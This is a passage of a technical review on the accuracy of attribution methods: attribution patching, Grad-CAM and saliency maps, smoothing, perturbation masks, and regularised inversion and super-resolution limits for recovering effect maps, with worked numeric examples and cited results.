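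For facts, the correction is stable but helps little. Five steps reduced the error by about 8% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 6% in Gemma-2-9B. Overly long steps are probably not the main cause of the remaining error. With enough steps, both the correction and integrated gradients should in theory reach the exact effect. Integrated gradients makes a different kind of error at each step, yet its error leveled off at almost the same values as the correction's, 40.57 for Gemma-2-2B and 63.91 for Pythia-410M. On the difficult Pythia task, raising integrated gradients from 10 steps to 35 increased its error from 17.26 to 18.47.

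The correction changes which heads rank near the top more than it changes the ranking as a whole. On the year task in GPT-2 small, a five-step correction raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. On the indirect-object task in the same model, the one-step correction barely changed the rank correlation over all 144 heads (0.567 against 0.568). The overlap matters more to a researcher who keeps only the top heads.

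No method is best for every purpose. On the error measure in the table above, GIM was worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases, as one would expect, since GIM estimates joint changes and the test is a single patch. GIM did better on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where it matched or beat the five-step correction in all six combinations of model and task for which both papers give results. In Gemma-2-2B on the indirect-object task, for example, it scored 3.54 and the correction scored 2.15. The two sets of scores come from separate runs, so small differences between them mean little.

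### How large should an intervention be?

Without access to gradients, an experimenter can estimate a component's local effect by making a small change and dividing the response by the size of that change. Erramilli's bound on the error w, with its parts for curvature, noise and sampling, shows how to choose the size. If ε is the size of the change, the parts that depend on it are at most

(L/2) ε κ² + τ/ε.

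L limits the curvature of the network's response. κ² is the largest average squared distance that the planned interventions move the activations when ε is 1. τ is the error in the raw difference between two runs. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, at

ε = √(2τ / (Lκ²)).

For example, let Lκ² be 0.5 and τ be 0.01. The best size is ε = √0.04 = 0.2, where curvature and noise each contribute 0.05 to the error limit of 0.10. With ε = 1, curvature raises the limit to 0.26, and with ε = 0.05, noise raises it to 0.21. If τ were four times as large, the best size and the smallest limit would both double.

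The formula can't be used to choose a patch size when the researcher wants to know the effect of a particular patch, because that question already fixes the size. Its noise term also doesn't affect the small steps of the multi-step correction. A backward pass computes a slope without dividing the difference between two runs, so apart from rounding, the only drawback of short steps is the extra computing time. Erramilli presents the formula as a guide to what a study would have to measure, and did not estimate L and τ to set the sizes in the experiments.

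Those experiments do show the curvature side of the trade-off. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, attribution patching predicted the response to new interventions with an R² of 0.943 at size 5 and 0.818 at size 8. The response levelled off at the larger size, so the gradient overestimated it. A single scaling factor, fitted to exact measurements, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

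### Two robots, two answers

A gradient map that works in one model may not work in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, including swapping "left" for "right" and deleting the text, and patched the attention output of each layer in the part of the model that generates the movements. They measured the error of the predicted movement relative to a recorded demonstration.

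For a subset of layers that were also patched exactly, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The gradient's largest errors in π0.5 came from reversed directions. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the gradient estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were strongly negative, reaching about −0.35. A map made from the gradient would show these layers as inactive. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, though rank-order agreement improved somewhat, from 0.097 to 0.251.

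Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the response to reversed directions may involve a threshold or saturation, but their experiment does not establish why the results differ between the two models, which also differ in size, training and how the instruction reaches the movement generator. Both models were evaluated with the same score, so a curved score cannot be the whole explanation. Exact patches on a sample of layers were enough to reveal the failure.

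## Why are image heatmaps coarse or noisy?

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares the two main kinds of heatmap for image classifiers. Pixel-gradient maps, called saliency maps, are detailed but tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM maps are cleaner and more specific to the class but much coarser.

### The grid behind a Grad-CAM map

Classic image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture. Each filter's responses form a grid called a channel. Some layers move their filters two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), which halves the grid's width and height. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, does this halving five times, producing the 7 × 7 grid of 32-pixel cells.

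Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute one weight per channel. If y is the score for the class, before any conversion to probabilities, and Aₖ(i, j) is the value of channel k in cell (i, j), the weight is the average gradient over all Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heat in a cell is then the weighted sum of the channels, with negative totals set to zero:

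heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The last step enlarges the grid 32 times in each dimension by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. If two neighbouring cells have heats of 0.2 and 1.0, the pixels halfway between their centres get 0.6, whatever the picture shows there. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) calculates that interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in such a map.

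The grid is often visible in the heatmap. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods on eight networks and found square blocks in the Grad-CAM maps of several image transformers. The block edges lined up with the cells of the 7 × 7 grid. One of these networks, Swin-B, restricts attention to small windows, which could also leave square marks. But PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, which don't use Swin's shifting windows, showed the same blocks or stronger ones.

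Averaging the gradients over the grid suppresses noise but also loses information about location. If a channel has a gradient of +2 in ten cells, −2 in ten others and 0 elsewhere, its weight is zero and it disappears from the map, just as two opposing heads cancel in a layer-level patch. Jalwana and colleagues warn against using each cell's own gradient instead, because gradients are so sensitive to small changes that the resulting map can mislead.

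### Receptive fields are wider than cells

A cell's receptive field is the region of the picture that can influence its value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for a network with a single path from input to output as

r = 1 + Σ (filter width − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers),

with one term per layer. Three layers with filters 3 pixels wide and a stride of 2 give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels, although neighbouring cells are only 8 pixels apart. For VGG-16, another standard classifier, the width is 212 pixels, and for ResNet-50 it is 483, with cells 32 pixels apart in both. Every pixel of a 224 × 224 picture can therefore influence every cell of ResNet-50's last grid.

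Most pixels in the receptive field of a feature-map cell have little influence on it, because pixels near the edge reach the cell by far fewer routes through the layers than pixels near the centre. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that in simplified networks the influence follows a bell curve. For n layers with uniform filters of width k and a stride of 1, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers with 3-pixel filters have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence comes from the middle 15 pixels.

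The effective receptive field is still much wider than a cell in real networks. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label street scenes, with cells 16 pixels apart and a theoretical receptive field of 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after it, roughly nine times the width of a cell. A cell in such a network may be hot because of something four cells away. Interpolation still places the heat over the cell, so the map can be much coarser than its grid.

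### Why input gradients are noisy

The gradient with respect to the pixels avoids the grid because the backward pass continues to the input and gives each pixel its own rate of change. The resulting maps often look like scattered dots. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer determines whether the dots are detail or noise.

The maps may be accurate, and the network may really depend on scattered pixels. Another possibility is that the gradient changes erratically from one picture to the next. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, tracked the gradient for a single pixel while changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The gradient fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every intermediate picture correctly. Such networks are built from functions with sharp corners (a ReLU, for example, passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero),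 so their gradients need not vary smoothly. A third possibility is saturation, in which an important pixel has a tiny gradient because the network's response to it is flat. Such flat regions also cause attribution patching to fail.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed that the noise arises because networks pass on irrelevant features instead of filtering them out. They replaced the top left corner of every training picture with a 10 × 10 patch of random values, which could not help to classify anything, and trained a network on the result. Its test accuracy barely changed, but its saliency maps still had non-zero values in the patch. A non-zero gradient means that slightly changing the patch would change the score, so Kim and colleagues go too far in calling such maps untruthful if the question is what the output responds to. The experiment does show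 that a highlighted pixel is not necessarily evidence for the class, though, as Kim and colleagues note, some of the noise may not come from irrelevant features.

Strides and pooling add regular patterns to heatmaps. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, moved two pixels at a time. Each pixel meets exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is the filter repeated across the image, whatever the image contains. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traced similar checkerboards in a version of ResNet-50 to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block and so passes the gradient back only to that value's position. The gradients near the output showed no strong pattern of this kind.

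### What smoothing removes

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the saliency maps:

smoothed map(x) = (1/n) Σ map(x + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture. It reports that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked best by eye, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The copies differ in pixel values but not in position, so the averaging blurs across similar pictures rather than directly spreading heat to neighbouring pixels as interpolation does. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in the original picture but ranges evenly between +3 and −3 across the noisy copies, its smoothed value is about zero, and the smoothed map no longer describes how the network responds at the original picture.

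The amount of noise determines which variations survive. For a version that squares the gradients, *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) shows that averaging with noise of standard deviation σ weights each frequency ω by

‖ω‖² exp(−8π²σ²‖ω‖²).

Frequency here means how quickly the score fluctuates as the picture changes. The weight on each frequency peaks at ‖ω‖ = 1/(2√2πσ), so doubling the noise σ halves the frequency the map emphasises. Two noise settings can therefore give contradictory maps of the same picture, and neither setting is the correct one.

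*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports that smoothing makes maps less dependent on the randomness of training but can move them further from the original gradient. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that Grad-CAM gains smoothness by explaining a substitute for the network. They also note that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. When they do, some of the speckle that smoothing removes reflects pixels the network uses.

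Smoothing also adds error. A pure white pixel is already at the top of the valid range, so noise pushes it out of range in half of the copies, and the network processes values that no picture contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that noise from these out-of-range samples makes up as much as 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map.

### Masks and their cost

Perturbation methods hide part of the picture, run the network again and record the change in the score, without using gradients. Activation patching does something similar inside a network. Occlusion slides a grey square across the picture. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, hides random sets of them and fits a linear model to the scores. RISE uses random masks and gives each pixel the average score over the masked pictures in which it was visible.

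The size of the hidden square sets the resolution, since one run cannot separate the effects of two parts of the image covered by the same square. Smaller squares need more runs. Covering a 224 × 224 image without overlap takes 49 runs with squares 32 pixels wide, 784 with squares 8 pixels wide and 50,176 with single pixels. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, an occlusion map took 11 seconds on average, LIME 1.5 seconds and RISE 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM.

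Smaller squares can also miss effects. Hiding an eight-pixel square on a dog's ear may change nothing because the rest of the ear is still visible, as with the bands of image tokens in Huang's experiment. RISE hides many places at once, but this mixes their effects. Suppose the score is 0.6 when the object is visible and 0 when it is not, and each place is visible in half of the masked images. The object gets a value of 0.6, and every background pixel gets 0.3, because the object was visible in half of the images that included that pixel. With a finite number of masks, the background values also vary by chance.

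Jalwana and colleagues object that perturbation methods are computationally practical only when the masks are restricted, for example to smooth shapes, and that this restriction influences the map. This is a fair criticism of the fine detail. Real perturbations do support Grad-CAM at a coarse scale, because Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps look very similar to occlusion maps.

### What a pointing score measures

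Researchers often test heatmaps with the pointing game, which counts a hit when the hottest pixel falls inside the object. Nishankar and colleagues ran it on 1,000 pictures, using a rectangular box around each object. The boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so a random point scored 0.61. They then measured the share of the map's heat within the object's exact outline, a measure on which a random map scores 0.18.

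| Network | Grad-CAM, hits | Grad-CAM, heat on object | SmoothGrad, hits | SmoothGrad, heat on object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

Nishankar and colleagues tested heatmap methods on ResNet-50 and on transformers, which process a picture as patches. On Swin-B and MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM hit the box around the object every time, but 40 to 49% of its heat lay off the object. None of the gradient or Grad-CAM-type methods they scored this way put more than 60% of its heat on the object in any network.

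A heatmap can get a perfect pointing score with very poor resolution, because the score uses only the hottest pixel. Blurring the rest of the map would not lower the score, and a coarse blob centred on a large object still counts as a hit. In a comparison by Jalwana and colleagues, a method that always pointed at the centre of the picture scored 69.6% on one standard set of photographs and 27.8% on another. The test is better at detecting failure. Grad-CAM scored 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is below the score of a random point, so its peak is in the wrong place.

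Grid size cannot explain that failure, because EfficientViT-B2 has the same 7 × 7 grid as Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues attribute it to EfficientViT-B2's form of attention, which gives every cell a receptive field covering the whole image. Across 20 images, activity in EfficientViT-B2's last layer was much more evenly spread than in Swin-B's. This fits their explanation, although the networks also differ in size and training.

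The share of heat on the object is a stricter test, but it does not measure resolution alone. The average object in this set is about as large as a square of 96 × 96 pixels. If that square lines up with the grid, it fills exactly nine cells, and a map that colours them evenly scores 1. If it is shifted by half a cell in both directions, it touches 16 cells, and colouring them evenly scores 0.56. Much of Grad-CAM's stray heat could therefore come from the grid, but the pixel-level methods have no such grid and did no better overall. Heat on the background can also be correct if the network uses the background to recognise the object.

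Nishankar and colleagues also checked whether hiding pixels changed the score in proportion to their heatmap values. The results clustered around zero for every method, so this test could not show which maps were closer to the network's behaviour.

### More detail from the same network

The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes several ways to sharpen these maps. Some methods use many altered copies of an image to reverse the downsampling, and others train an upsampler. Simpler methods only recombine what the network already computes.

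Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer can give a finer map, because the grid there may have 56 × 56 cells, each 4 pixels wide. But early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps are much less specific to the class. LayerCAM gives each cell its own gradient weight instead of using one weight per channel, which makes maps from early layers more usable.

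Another way to sharpen a heatmap is to combine layers. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) proposes RefineCAM, which takes maps from one early layer and several deeper layers, enlarges them to the size of the picture and multiplies them pixel by pixel. If the early map gives 0.8 to both an edge of the object and a patch of background, and a deep map gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the products are 0.72 and 0.08, so the background fades while the edge stays sharply located.

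Multiplying the maps cannot restore a region that one of them missed, as Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge. It also cannot remove irrelevant detail inside the deep layer's blob. If a cat lies on a striped carpet and the blob covers both, the product keeps the early layer's responses to both the carpet and the fur. The sharp lines come from the early layer, but the evidence that they matter for "cat" is still no more spatially precise than the blob.

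Domeniconi and colleagues scored RefineCAM with ARCC, a composite measure that runs from 0 to 1 for ordinary maps. A map scores higher if removing the hottest pixels lowers the network's confidence more than removing the coldest, if the map covers little of the picture, and if the map stays similar when the picture is masked with it. The table shows the mean score over 1,000 photographs before and after refinement, always starting from the earliest layer tested.

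| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

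Refinement raised the score in 13 of the 20 cases. It lowered the score for four of the five methods on Swin-Tiny, and for Guided Grad-CAM on every network. Guided Grad-CAM already multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level gradient map, so multiplying again may remove too much.

The gains are relative to noisy early-layer maps, so they do not show that RefineCAM beats the usual last-layer map. ARCC also rewards maps that cover less of the picture, and multiplying values below 1 tends to shrink a map. Domeniconi and colleagues demonstrate this sensitivity by changing only the contrast of one map, which lowered its ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63 even though the ranking of its pixels stayed the same. They found that ARCC tracked map quality better than the other measures on artificial pictures of small shapes with known correct maps, but the photographs in the table have no known correct map.

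CAMERAS (Jalwana et al., 2021) uses the last layer and enlarges the picture instead. It runs the network on copies of increasing size, up to about 1,000 pixels a side, and discards any copy that changes the predicted class. It then resizes the activations and gradients to the original picture size, averages each over the remaining copies, and multiplies the two averages cell by cell. At the largest size, a cell 32 pixels wide spans only about 7 pixels of the original picture.

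With ResNet-50, CAMERAS raised the pointing score from Grad-CAM's 90.4% to 94.2% on the PASCAL VOC photographs and from 57.3% to 69.9% on the COCO photographs. With VGG-16, it scored slightly lower than Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC (86.2% against 86.6%) and slightly higher on COCO (55.4% against 54.2%). Jalwana and colleagues point out that the pointing game ignores the precision they were trying to gain, so they also divided the network's confidence in a picture masked by the map by the map's average heat. On ResNet, this ratio was 3.20 for CAMERAS and 2.33 for Grad-CAM, but it also favours compact maps. Some of the added detail may describe how the network handles a larger picture, because the enlarged copies are different inputs on which it might reach the same answer from different details.

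## When can regularised inversion recover blurred detail?

RefineCAM and CAMERAS sharpen a heatmap by using more of what the network computes. Another approach is to try to undo the blur in the readings by calculation. In the equation y = Ax + w, the experimenter knows A and the readings y, and solves for the effect map x. Astronomers, microscopists and seismologists have worked on the same problem for decades, and mathematicians have proved fairly precisely when it can be solved.

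### Why undoing a blur magnifies noise

Suppose two heads have effects of 2 and 0, and two experiments change both heads in slightly different proportions. The first moves head 1 by 0.55 of a full patch and head 2 by 0.45, and the second swaps these amounts. The rows of A are then (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), and error-free readings would be 1.10 and 0.90. With errors of +0.05 and −0.05, the experimenter sees 1.15 and 0.85.

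Plain inversion solves the two equations as if the readings had no error. The readings add up to 2.0, so the effects must also add up to 2.0. The readings differ by 0.30, which is a tenth of the difference between the effects, so the effects must differ by 3.0. The estimated effects are therefore 2.5 and −0.5, which means an error of about 5% in the readings has made an inert head look harmful.

The sum came out right and the difference came out wrong because A treats these two patterns differently. It passes the pattern (1, 1) unchanged and shrinks the pattern (1, −1) to a tenth of its size. The factors 1 and 0.1 are the singular values of A. Any matrix has a set of perpendicular patterns that it stretches or shrinks by such factors, and plain inversion divides by them:

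recovered strength of a pattern = true strength + (noise in that pattern) / (singular value)

The noise (+0.05, −0.05) lies entirely in the difference pattern, so inversion magnifies it tenfold to (+0.5, −0.5). Noise of (+0.05, +0.05) would have shifted each effect by only 0.05.

With a blur, the fine patterns have the smallest singular values. For example, one blur replaces each value in a long row with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. It leaves a row of equal values unchanged, halves the height of the repeating wave 1, 0, −1, 0, and turns the faster alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros.

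*The Image Deblurring Problem* (Austin, Español and Pasha, 2022) works through a picture of 64 × 64 pixels whose blur has singular values spanning about 13 orders of magnitude. After adding noise equal to 0.1% of the blurred picture, too little to notice by eye, they solved the equations directly and got a result that looked nothing like the original. The picture's contribution to the data shrinks along with the singular values, while the noise stays about equally strong in every pattern, so beyond a certain fineness the data are mostly noise. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed because tiny changes in the data cause huge changes in the answer.

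### Patterns that leave no trace

If a singular value is exactly 0, division cannot recover the corresponding pattern. The patterns that A sends to zero form its null space, and adding any of them to the map leaves the error-free readings unchanged. A always has a nonzero null space when there are fewer experiments than components.

In the earlier example, two heads with effects of 3.0 and −2.9 gave a layer reading of 0.1. That experiment's matrix is the single row (1, 1), whose null space contains every multiple of (1, −1), so even a perfectly accurate reading cannot separate the heads. A method that returns one map needs some other rule to choose among the maps whose effects sum to 0.1. Choosing the map with the smallest sum of squared effects gives (0.05, 0.05), and allowing only one active head gives (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1). All three are far from the true effects, (3.0, −2.9).

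Patching heads one at a time and stopping before the last one also leaves a null space. Erramilli points out that the entire effect may lie in an unpatched component.

### Ridge, lasso and total variation

Regularised inversion adds a penalty to the misfit between the map and the readings. The penalty encodes an assumption about the map, and its weight λ sets how much that assumption counts relative to the data.

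Ridge regression, which the imaging literature calls Tikhonov regularisation, assumes that effects are small:

minimise ‖Ax − y‖² + λ Σ xᵢ²

Here ‖Ax − y‖² is the sum of the squared misfits. Ridge has an exact description in terms of singular values. It performs the plain inversion and then multiplies each pattern by a filter factor,

s² / (s² + λ),

where s is the pattern's singular value. The factor is close to 1 when s² is much larger than λ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. (Austin and colleagues write λ² where this formula has λ.) In the example with λ = 0.01, the sum pattern keeps 1/1.01 = 99% of its strength and the difference pattern keeps 0.01/0.02 = 50%. The difference falls from 3.0 to 1.5, and ridge returns about (1.74, 0.24). The false harmful effect has gone, but head 2 now appears slightly helpful. Ridge damps fine patterns and never restores one from the null space,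 so its maps err towards smoothness.

Lasso assumes that few components have effects:

minimise ‖Ax − y‖² + λ Σ |xᵢ|

Reducing an effect from 0.1 to 0 lowers its square by 0.01 but its absolute value by 0.1, so lasso, which penalises absolute values, often sets weak effects to exactly zero where ridge would leave them small. A larger λ gives a sparser map. Lasso also avoids the search required when penalising the number of non-zero effects directly, which would mean checking about 481 million combinations to find the best five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

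Total variation assumes that the map consists of flat regions with sharp edges:

minimise ‖Ax − y‖² + λ Σ |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|

Total variation sums the absolute values of the jumps between neighbours, so it penalises one large jump no more than many small ones that add up to it. Austin and colleagues compare it with a penalty that squares the same jumps, on a picture made of uniform areas, and the results differ greatly. Ridge filters out the fine patterns that sharp edges need. Total variation makes sense only for components that have neighbours, such as layers, token positions and pixels. It doesn't make sense for the heads within a layer, because head 6 is no closer to head 7 than to head 2.

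There are several ways to set λ. One is to raise it until the misfit equals the known size of the noise, since the true map would leave a misfit of that size. Another is to plot the misfit against the size of the solution for many values of λ and choose the λ at the sharp bend in the curve. A third is cross-validation, which leaves out some readings and chooses the λ that best predicts them from the rest.

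### The same readings from two different maps

Now assume that only one of the two heads above matters. The best fit with head 1 alone gives it an effect of 2.01 and has a misfit of 0.070, just under the noise size of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. The best fit with head 2 alone has a misfit of 0.35. The method therefore returns (2.01, 0), which is much closer to the true (2, 0) than the estimates from plain inversion or ridge.

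Suppose instead that the true effects are (1, 1) and the errors are the same, so the readings are 1.05 and 0.95. The one-component fit returns (1.99, 0), again with a misfit of 0.070. This nearly doubles one head's effect and removes the other's, but the misfit is no larger than the noise, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

No analysis of these readings could do better, because effects of (2, 0) with errors of −0.05 and +0.05 would also have produced 1.05 and 0.95, and those errors are no larger than the ones (1, 1) requires. Total variation with λ = 0.01, treating the heads as neighbours, returns (1, 1) from the same readings, which is correct here but would be wrong if the true effects were (2, 0). Lasso's penalty doesn't favour either answer, because (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same total. With λ set so that the misfit equals the noise, lasso returns (1.45, 0.45).

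More accurate readings would show whether the heads' effects are (2, 0) or (1, 1), and so would an experiment that changes the heads by more unequal amounts. For example, changing head 1 by 0.8 and head 2 by 0.2 would give a reading of 1.6 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, a difference much larger than the errors.

### When a few experiments are enough

If only a few components have effects, as lasso assumes, it can find the map from fewer experiments than there are components, provided the experiments are suitable. Suppose there are three heads and two experiments, one changing heads 1 and 2 and the other changing heads 2 and 3. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 1). If only head 2 matters, with an effect of 3, both readings are 3. The map (3, 0, 3) also fits these readings, but its absolute effects add up to 6, while those of (0, 3, 0) add up to 3, so lasso with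 a very small λ correctly returns (0, 3, 0). Lasso also finds the right map if only head 1 or only head 3 matters. But if heads 1 and 3 both have an effect of 3, the readings are again 3 and 3, and lasso still returns (0, 3, 0), assigning the whole effect to head 2, which has none.

The general condition is the null space property. Let v be any pattern in the null space and S any set of at most k components. The property holds if

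Σ |vᵢ| over S ≤ ρ × Σ |vᵢ| over all other components,

with the same ρ below 1 for every such v and S. No invisible pattern may have half or more of its weight on k components. In the three-head example the property holds for k = 1, with ρ = 1/2, and fails for k = 2. Without noise, the smallest map in absolute size is the true one for every map with at most k effects if and only if A has this property, according to a theorem restated in *Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Basis Pursuit with Global Linear Convergence Rate* (2020).

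Checking the property for a large matrix is hard, so researchers usually work with conditions that imply it. The best known is the restricted isometry property, which requires every small group of columns to be nearly perpendicular and of nearly equal length. *Preserving Injectivity under Subgaussian Mappings and Its Application to Compressed Sensing* (2017) notes that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. A simpler condition uses the coherence M, the largest overlap between any two columns after each is scaled to length 1. Lasso's noiseless version succeeds if the number of effects is below ½(1/M + 1). The two columns in the running example have an overlap of 0.98, so the limit is 1.01 and the guarantee covers only a single effect.

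Random experiments meet these conditions with high probability. Among N components of which k matter, the number of experiments needed is of the order

k log(N/k).

*Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proves that finding the k components that matter among n takes at least about k ln(n/k) experiments, up to a constant factor, if the method must handle maps that are only approximately sparse. The logarithm arises because the experimenter doesn't know in advance which components matter. The same number is enough, again up to a constant factor, with random matrices of mostly 0s and a few 1s, which an experimenter can implement by patching random groups of components. Leaving out the constant, finding 5 heads among 144 takes about 5 × ln(144/5) ≈ 17 experiments, and finding 100 neurons among 37,000 takes about 590.

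Noise sets a minimum worst-case error that no method can beat. *The recoverability limit for superresolution via sparsity* (Demanet and Nguyen, 2015) bounds this error using ε, the smallest singular value found among all groups of 2k columns of A, where k is the number of non-zero effects. If the noise has size σ, the worst-case error of the best possible method lies between σ/(2ε) and 2σ/ε. The groups have 2k columns because two maps with k effects each can differ in up to 2k places, and if A almost erases their difference, the readings fit both.

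In the two-head example, k is 1, ε is 0.1 and σ is 0.071, so the best method's worst-case error lies between 0.35 and 1.41, even if the method uses the fact that only one head matters. For example, a single effect of size 1 gives error-free readings of 0.55 and 0.45 if it is on head 1, and 0.45 and 0.55 if it is on head 2. If the experimenter sees 0.50 and 0.50, the errors are equally large in both cases, so the readings don't show which head is responsible. An effect of size 2 can't be confused like this. Whether these two experiments can identify the responsible head therefore depends on how strong the effect is relative to the noise.

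### How far apart two effects must lie

Random experiments help when the experimenter can choose the rows of A. A fixed blur sets the rows in advance and gives neighbouring components nearly identical columns. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution* (Candès and Fernandez-Granda, 2012) gives an example with 512 positions and a fourfold loss of resolution, in which the smallest singular value of just eight adjacent columns is 0.00003. Recovery then depends on the distance between the effects.

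The standard model has point sources on a line and an instrument that passes only frequencies up to f waves per unit of length. The classical resolution limit is the Rayleigh length, 1/(2f). The super-resolution factor (SRF) is the number of grid points that fit into one Rayleigh length, so it measures how much finer than that limit the map is meant to be.

Donoho showed in 1992 that the worst-case error depends on how tightly the sources cluster. As Demanet and Nguyen summarise the result, if no stretch of r Rayleigh lengths contains more than r sources, this error scales with the noise and grows at least like SRF^(2r − 1) and at most like SRF^(2r + 1). For exactly k sources on a grid, they proved that it grows like SRF^(2k − 1). At an SRF of 4, the worst-case error for one, two and three sources is therefore 4, 64 and 1,024 times the noise, up to constants.

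Candès and Fernandez-Granda showed that sources far enough apart avoid this growth. Without noise, minimising the total absolute size recovers any number of sources exactly if neighbours are at least 4 Rayleigh lengths apart and f is at least 128. With noise, the error on a grid is at most a constant times SRF² times the noise, however many sources there are. *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming* (2015) lowered the required distance to 2.52 Rayleigh lengths. Ferreira Da Costa and Dai (2018), in *A Tight Converse to the Spectral Resolution Limit via Convex Programming*, proved that the method can fail at distances just under 2. (These papers call the penalty the total-variation norm. It is a continuous version of lasso's penalty, not the one for flat regions.)

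Close sources are hard to separate mainly because their effects can cancel. A blur nearly erases a positive source next to an equally strong negative one, and it weakens longer alternating clusters far more. Candès and Fernandez-Granda give an example with a super-resolution factor (SRF) of 4, where the instrument passes less than one part in 10⁶⁷ of a pattern on 48 adjacent grid points. That pattern could not be recovered from noisy data even if the 48 positions were known in advance.

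If all sources have the same sign, this cancellation can't happen. *Super-Resolution of Positive Sources* (2015) shows that a convex method can then recover clustered sources stably when the noise is small. Opposite signs are common in effect maps of networks, so this result is of little use for them. In GPT-2 small, for instance, heads 10.0 and 10.7 are in the same layer but push the logit difference in opposite directions.

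For only two sources, the limit is a simple function of the noise. Liu and Ammari (2022), in *A mathematical theory of super-resolution and two-point resolution*, call the strength of the weaker source m and the largest error in any reading σ. In Rayleigh lengths, the smallest distance at which two sources can be told from one is

(4/π) × arcsin(√(σ/m)).

| Signal-to-noise ratio, m/σ | Smallest distance, in Rayleigh lengths |
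| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.13 |

Two sources can therefore be told apart below the classical limit once the signal is more than twice the noise. The failures just under 2 Rayleigh lengths concern long rows of sources with unfavourable signs, so they don't contradict this. At high ratios, halving the distance requires four times the signal-to-noise ratio. The required ratio also grows quickly with the number of sources. Liu and Ammari guarantee the correct count of n sources at one Rayleigh length if the ratio is at least (2e)²ⁿ⁻², where e is 2.718, which is about 30 for two sources, 870 for three and 26,000 for four. Their guarantee of stable positions needs a ratio of at least (2.36e)²ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 264 for two sources, 10,900 for three and 447,000 for four.

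### What changes when the object is a network

In a network, changing A also changes the error w, because each row of A is an intervention. Suppose there is no random noise and the two heads have effects of 2 and 0 as before, with an interaction of 1. The score then changes by 2a + ab when head 1 moves by a and head 2 by b.

| Experiments | Readings | Result of plain inversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
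| Each head alone | 2, 0 | (2, 0) |
| 0.55 and 0.45 of each head, then swapped | 1.35, 1.15 | (2.25, 0.25) |
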